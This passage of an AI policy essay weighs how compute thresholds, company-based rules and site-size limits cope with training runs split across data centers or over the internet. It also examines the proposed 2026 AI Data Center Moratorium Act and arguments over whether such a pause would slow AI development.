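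Thresholds for total computation count all the operations in a training run, wherever they happen. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). A 1 GW campus would pass that threshold in about two days. Anyone who trains such a model must publish a report when releasing it, according to ZwillGen, another law firm.

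The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The think tank Third Way notes that the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold because of what they can do.

SB 53 is partly a rule about companies, because it adds duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) would go further and drop the computation threshold. Its sample law covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced, general-purpose AI. Anthropic spent nearly ten times that on computing in a single quarter of 2026, so the leading developers would almost certainly qualify.

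Ball and Ramakrishnan, who weren't writing about split runs, object to computation thresholds mainly on the grounds that training computation has become a worse guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from September 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics although it almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. It did so partly by using more computation on each answer.

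They also argue that the total is hard to define, because lawmakers would have to decide whether to count failed runs and the computation used to make synthetic training data. Split runs make this harder. In Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, generating attempts at problems took four times as much computation as updating the model. If a company put those two jobs in different states, the official total could be five times higher if both counted than if only the updating did.

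A spending threshold avoids these questions but would miss a small company that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that other kinds of rules may be needed too. A company could also divide itself into several legal entities, which the California Legislature anticipated in SB 53 by defining affiliates as entities under common control.

Covering the right company is only useful if the law also imposes requirements on it, and company-based rules have been fairly weak so far. The advocacy group ARI points out that no law requires a frontier developer's safety practices to be adequate.

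### One company with many sites

Kryś and colleagues expect multi-site training to let the leading companies get around their energy limits and become more dominant, which wouldn't make them harder to identify. But if a developer rents computing power from several cloud companies, each sees only part of the run, so none may know that the total exceeds a legal threshold. Kryś and colleagues therefore want cloud companies to check who their customers are and share information with one another. In July 2025 they thought this work was moving too slowly, though they didn't know how likely anyone was to avoid a threshold by splitting a run between providers.

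Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments can use computing power to govern AI, think the general worry about split training is overstated. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they argue that only around a dozen companies own data centers that could supply a frontier run, even across several locations. A government could track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips end up, and cloud companies already record how much computing each customer uses.

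The cost of the sites should help governments oversee split training runs. In Epoch AI's hypothetical 10 GW run, the 23 sites average about 435 MW, and each would cost around $13 billion at the usual $30 billion per gigawatt. Very few unknown developers could afford one of these sites, let alone all 23.

Site and chip records are more useful for identifying who is training models than for finding out what they are training. If a government knew that Google owned twenty large sites, it would still need Google to disclose which of them were used to train the same model. Chip records are also imperfect, since smugglers get many chips into China.

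Transformer adds that reinforcement learning could reduce the need for huge facilities and new fiber. Even then, someone would have to buy an enormous number of chips for a frontier run.

### Many owners over the internet

Training over the internet is harder to oversee because there might be no company to regulate. Kryś and colleagues worry that many more groups could build capable models, and that nobody could shut down a dangerous one. Today, even someone who downloads a powerful model needs a lot of specialized hardware to run it at scale, and most of that hardware is in data centers that a government can reach. A government could not shut down a model this way if it ran on a network of peers with no central operator.

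Companies such as Prime Intellect still organized the main split training runs, so regulators had someone to contact. Startups working on these runs had raised about $145 million, enough to pay for roughly 5 MW of an AI campus. Volunteers can contribute their own machines, but Folding@home, which simulates proteins on donated computers, had 280,000 GPUs at its peak, while a 1 GW campus holds around 370,000 far more powerful ones.

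Epoch AI notes that many proposals for monitoring AI depend on training over the internet staying far behind the frontier, as it has so far. Kryś and colleagues don't claim that it will catch up. They expect the largest companies to adopt any good ideas it produces, and they still think export controls on chips will matter, because these methods reduce communication but not computation.

They also see benefits. Shared models could stop a few companies from gaining too much power, and hospitals or carmakers might contribute private data without it leaving their own machines. They think governments may not need to intervene if internet training stays well behind and societies develop good defenses.

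### Which rules survive a split run

| Rule attaches to | One company, many sites | Many owners over the internet |
|---|---|---|
| A site above a size limit | Misses any site below the limit, and never measures the whole run | Covers almost none of the machines |
| Total computation | Works if the developer reports the sum | Works only if someone organizes the run and can report it |
| What the model can do | Works once someone has tested the model | Can bind companies that offer the model, but is hard to enforce during training |
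| The company | Works | Works only if a company organizes the run |
| Sales and exports of chips | Works, apart from smuggling | Works for new specialized chips, less well for machines people already own |

A few rich companies dominate frontier training, so a company-based rule looks like the best foundation for oversight. It could require each developer to report its large runs and the sites they used. Power records would help officials check these reports. A company whose campuses can draw 1.9 GW in total can do at most about 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days at typical efficiency, so officials would know the largest run it could plausibly be training.

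A rule that applies to individual sites can still cover a split training run if its threshold is low. A 1 GW threshold would miss all 23 sites in Epoch AI's 10 GW design, while a 20 MW threshold would cover every one. But the lower threshold would also cover many data centers that have nothing to do with frontier training.

### The proposed moratorium

That 20 MW figure comes from the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on March 25. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version on June 24, according to her office. Neither chamber has passed it. Unless both do so before the new Congress meets in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

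The Senate bill would stop construction of new AI data centers and upgrades to existing ones, including projects already under way. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", and any site above 20 MW that has liquid cooling or can supply 20 kW to a single rack. A GB200 rack draws more than 120 kW.

The pause would end only after Congress had passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly lifted it:

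- Federal officials would have to approve AI products before release.
- Workers would have to share in the gains, with policies to prevent AI from displacing them.
- New data centers couldn't raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and they would have to create union jobs.
- Affected communities could reject a data center.

Some of these conditions come from fear of AI itself. The bill's findings quote AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. Bernie Sanders's Senate office wrote in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) that the bill would slow AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up".

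Other calls for a national moratorium on new data centers come from the same complaints about utility bills and land that led counties to adopt their own pauses. On November 17, a group of House Democrats called for the moratorium at an event hosted by the campaign group Food & Water Watch. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) quotes Chellie Pingree of Maine on energy prices, strain on the grid and pollution. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* also bases its case mainly on utility bills and community protection, and calls for a time-limited pause so that states and utility commissions can write rules.

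These groups want the same pause but would accept different ways of ending it. A campus that paid for its own power lines and made no noise might satisfy a neighbor worried about bills, but it would not satisfy someone worried about extinction. That person might accept higher bills if the government tested every powerful model. Developers could weaken the coalition by offering communities better terms.

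### Whether a pause would slow AI

In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge calls the moratorium a "double-bank shot" because it would regulate buildings to limit computing power, and limit computing power to slow AI. She thinks construction would move to friendlier states and countries. When Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022, construction continued elsewhere in the region, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon have since committed billions to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Kimball argues in *A data center moratorium would be a gift to China* that a pause would disadvantage the United States without slowing AI.

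Singapore is a weak comparison for the United States because it is a small country with larger neighbors, while the United States has most of the world's AI computing power. Purser cites a projection that data center capacity in the Middle East will grow from 1 to 3.3 GW in five years. The five largest American AI sites added nearly that much IT power in the last eight months. Other countries might build faster if American sites closed to new projects, but they couldn't replace so much capacity quickly.

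The bill also bans exports of computing hardware for AI to any country without comparable laws. Probably no country has laws that meet all of these conditions, so the ban would cut off American allies as well as China. While Huawei remains far behind Nvidia, the ban would keep a lot of construction from moving abroad. Purser's better objection is that the ban would use America's influence over chips for domestic labor and environmental goals, and push other countries to develop their own supply.

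The argument about relocation is much stronger against local pauses. AI Now supports a national pause by citing a data center project that met opposition in Memphis and moved just across the state line, where it still affected the same air and water.

Split training weakens even a national pause, at least at first, because existing sites would keep running and a company could link them. In the earlier three-campus example, linking raises the largest run from 0.8 to 1.9 GW but leaves less capacity for experiments and inference. That increase equals about a year of the growth that EPRI projected. A pause would therefore limit a company's total computing power well before it limited the size of its largest model.

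Better chips could also add capacity at existing sites, unless the bill's ban on upgrades covers installing them. It might, because the bill counts server racks as part of a data center, but the text doesn't define an upgrade.

People who mainly want to slow AI have more direct options. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Sanders and Casar proposed in September 2026, would ban systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules. Those limits apply to developers and their systems, so splitting a run across sites would make no legal difference. In July, staff from several AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "pace" development, though Fortune (2026) reported that they didn't ask any company to slow down yet.

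Purser would rather have Congress fund an AI safety institute that could require tests of frontier models. A reader commented on her essay that the moratorium might still help by uniting people worried about jobs and the environment with people worried about AI risk. For now, the bill is more likely to build that coalition than to stop construction, since the Trump administration wants more data centers and the president could veto the bill.
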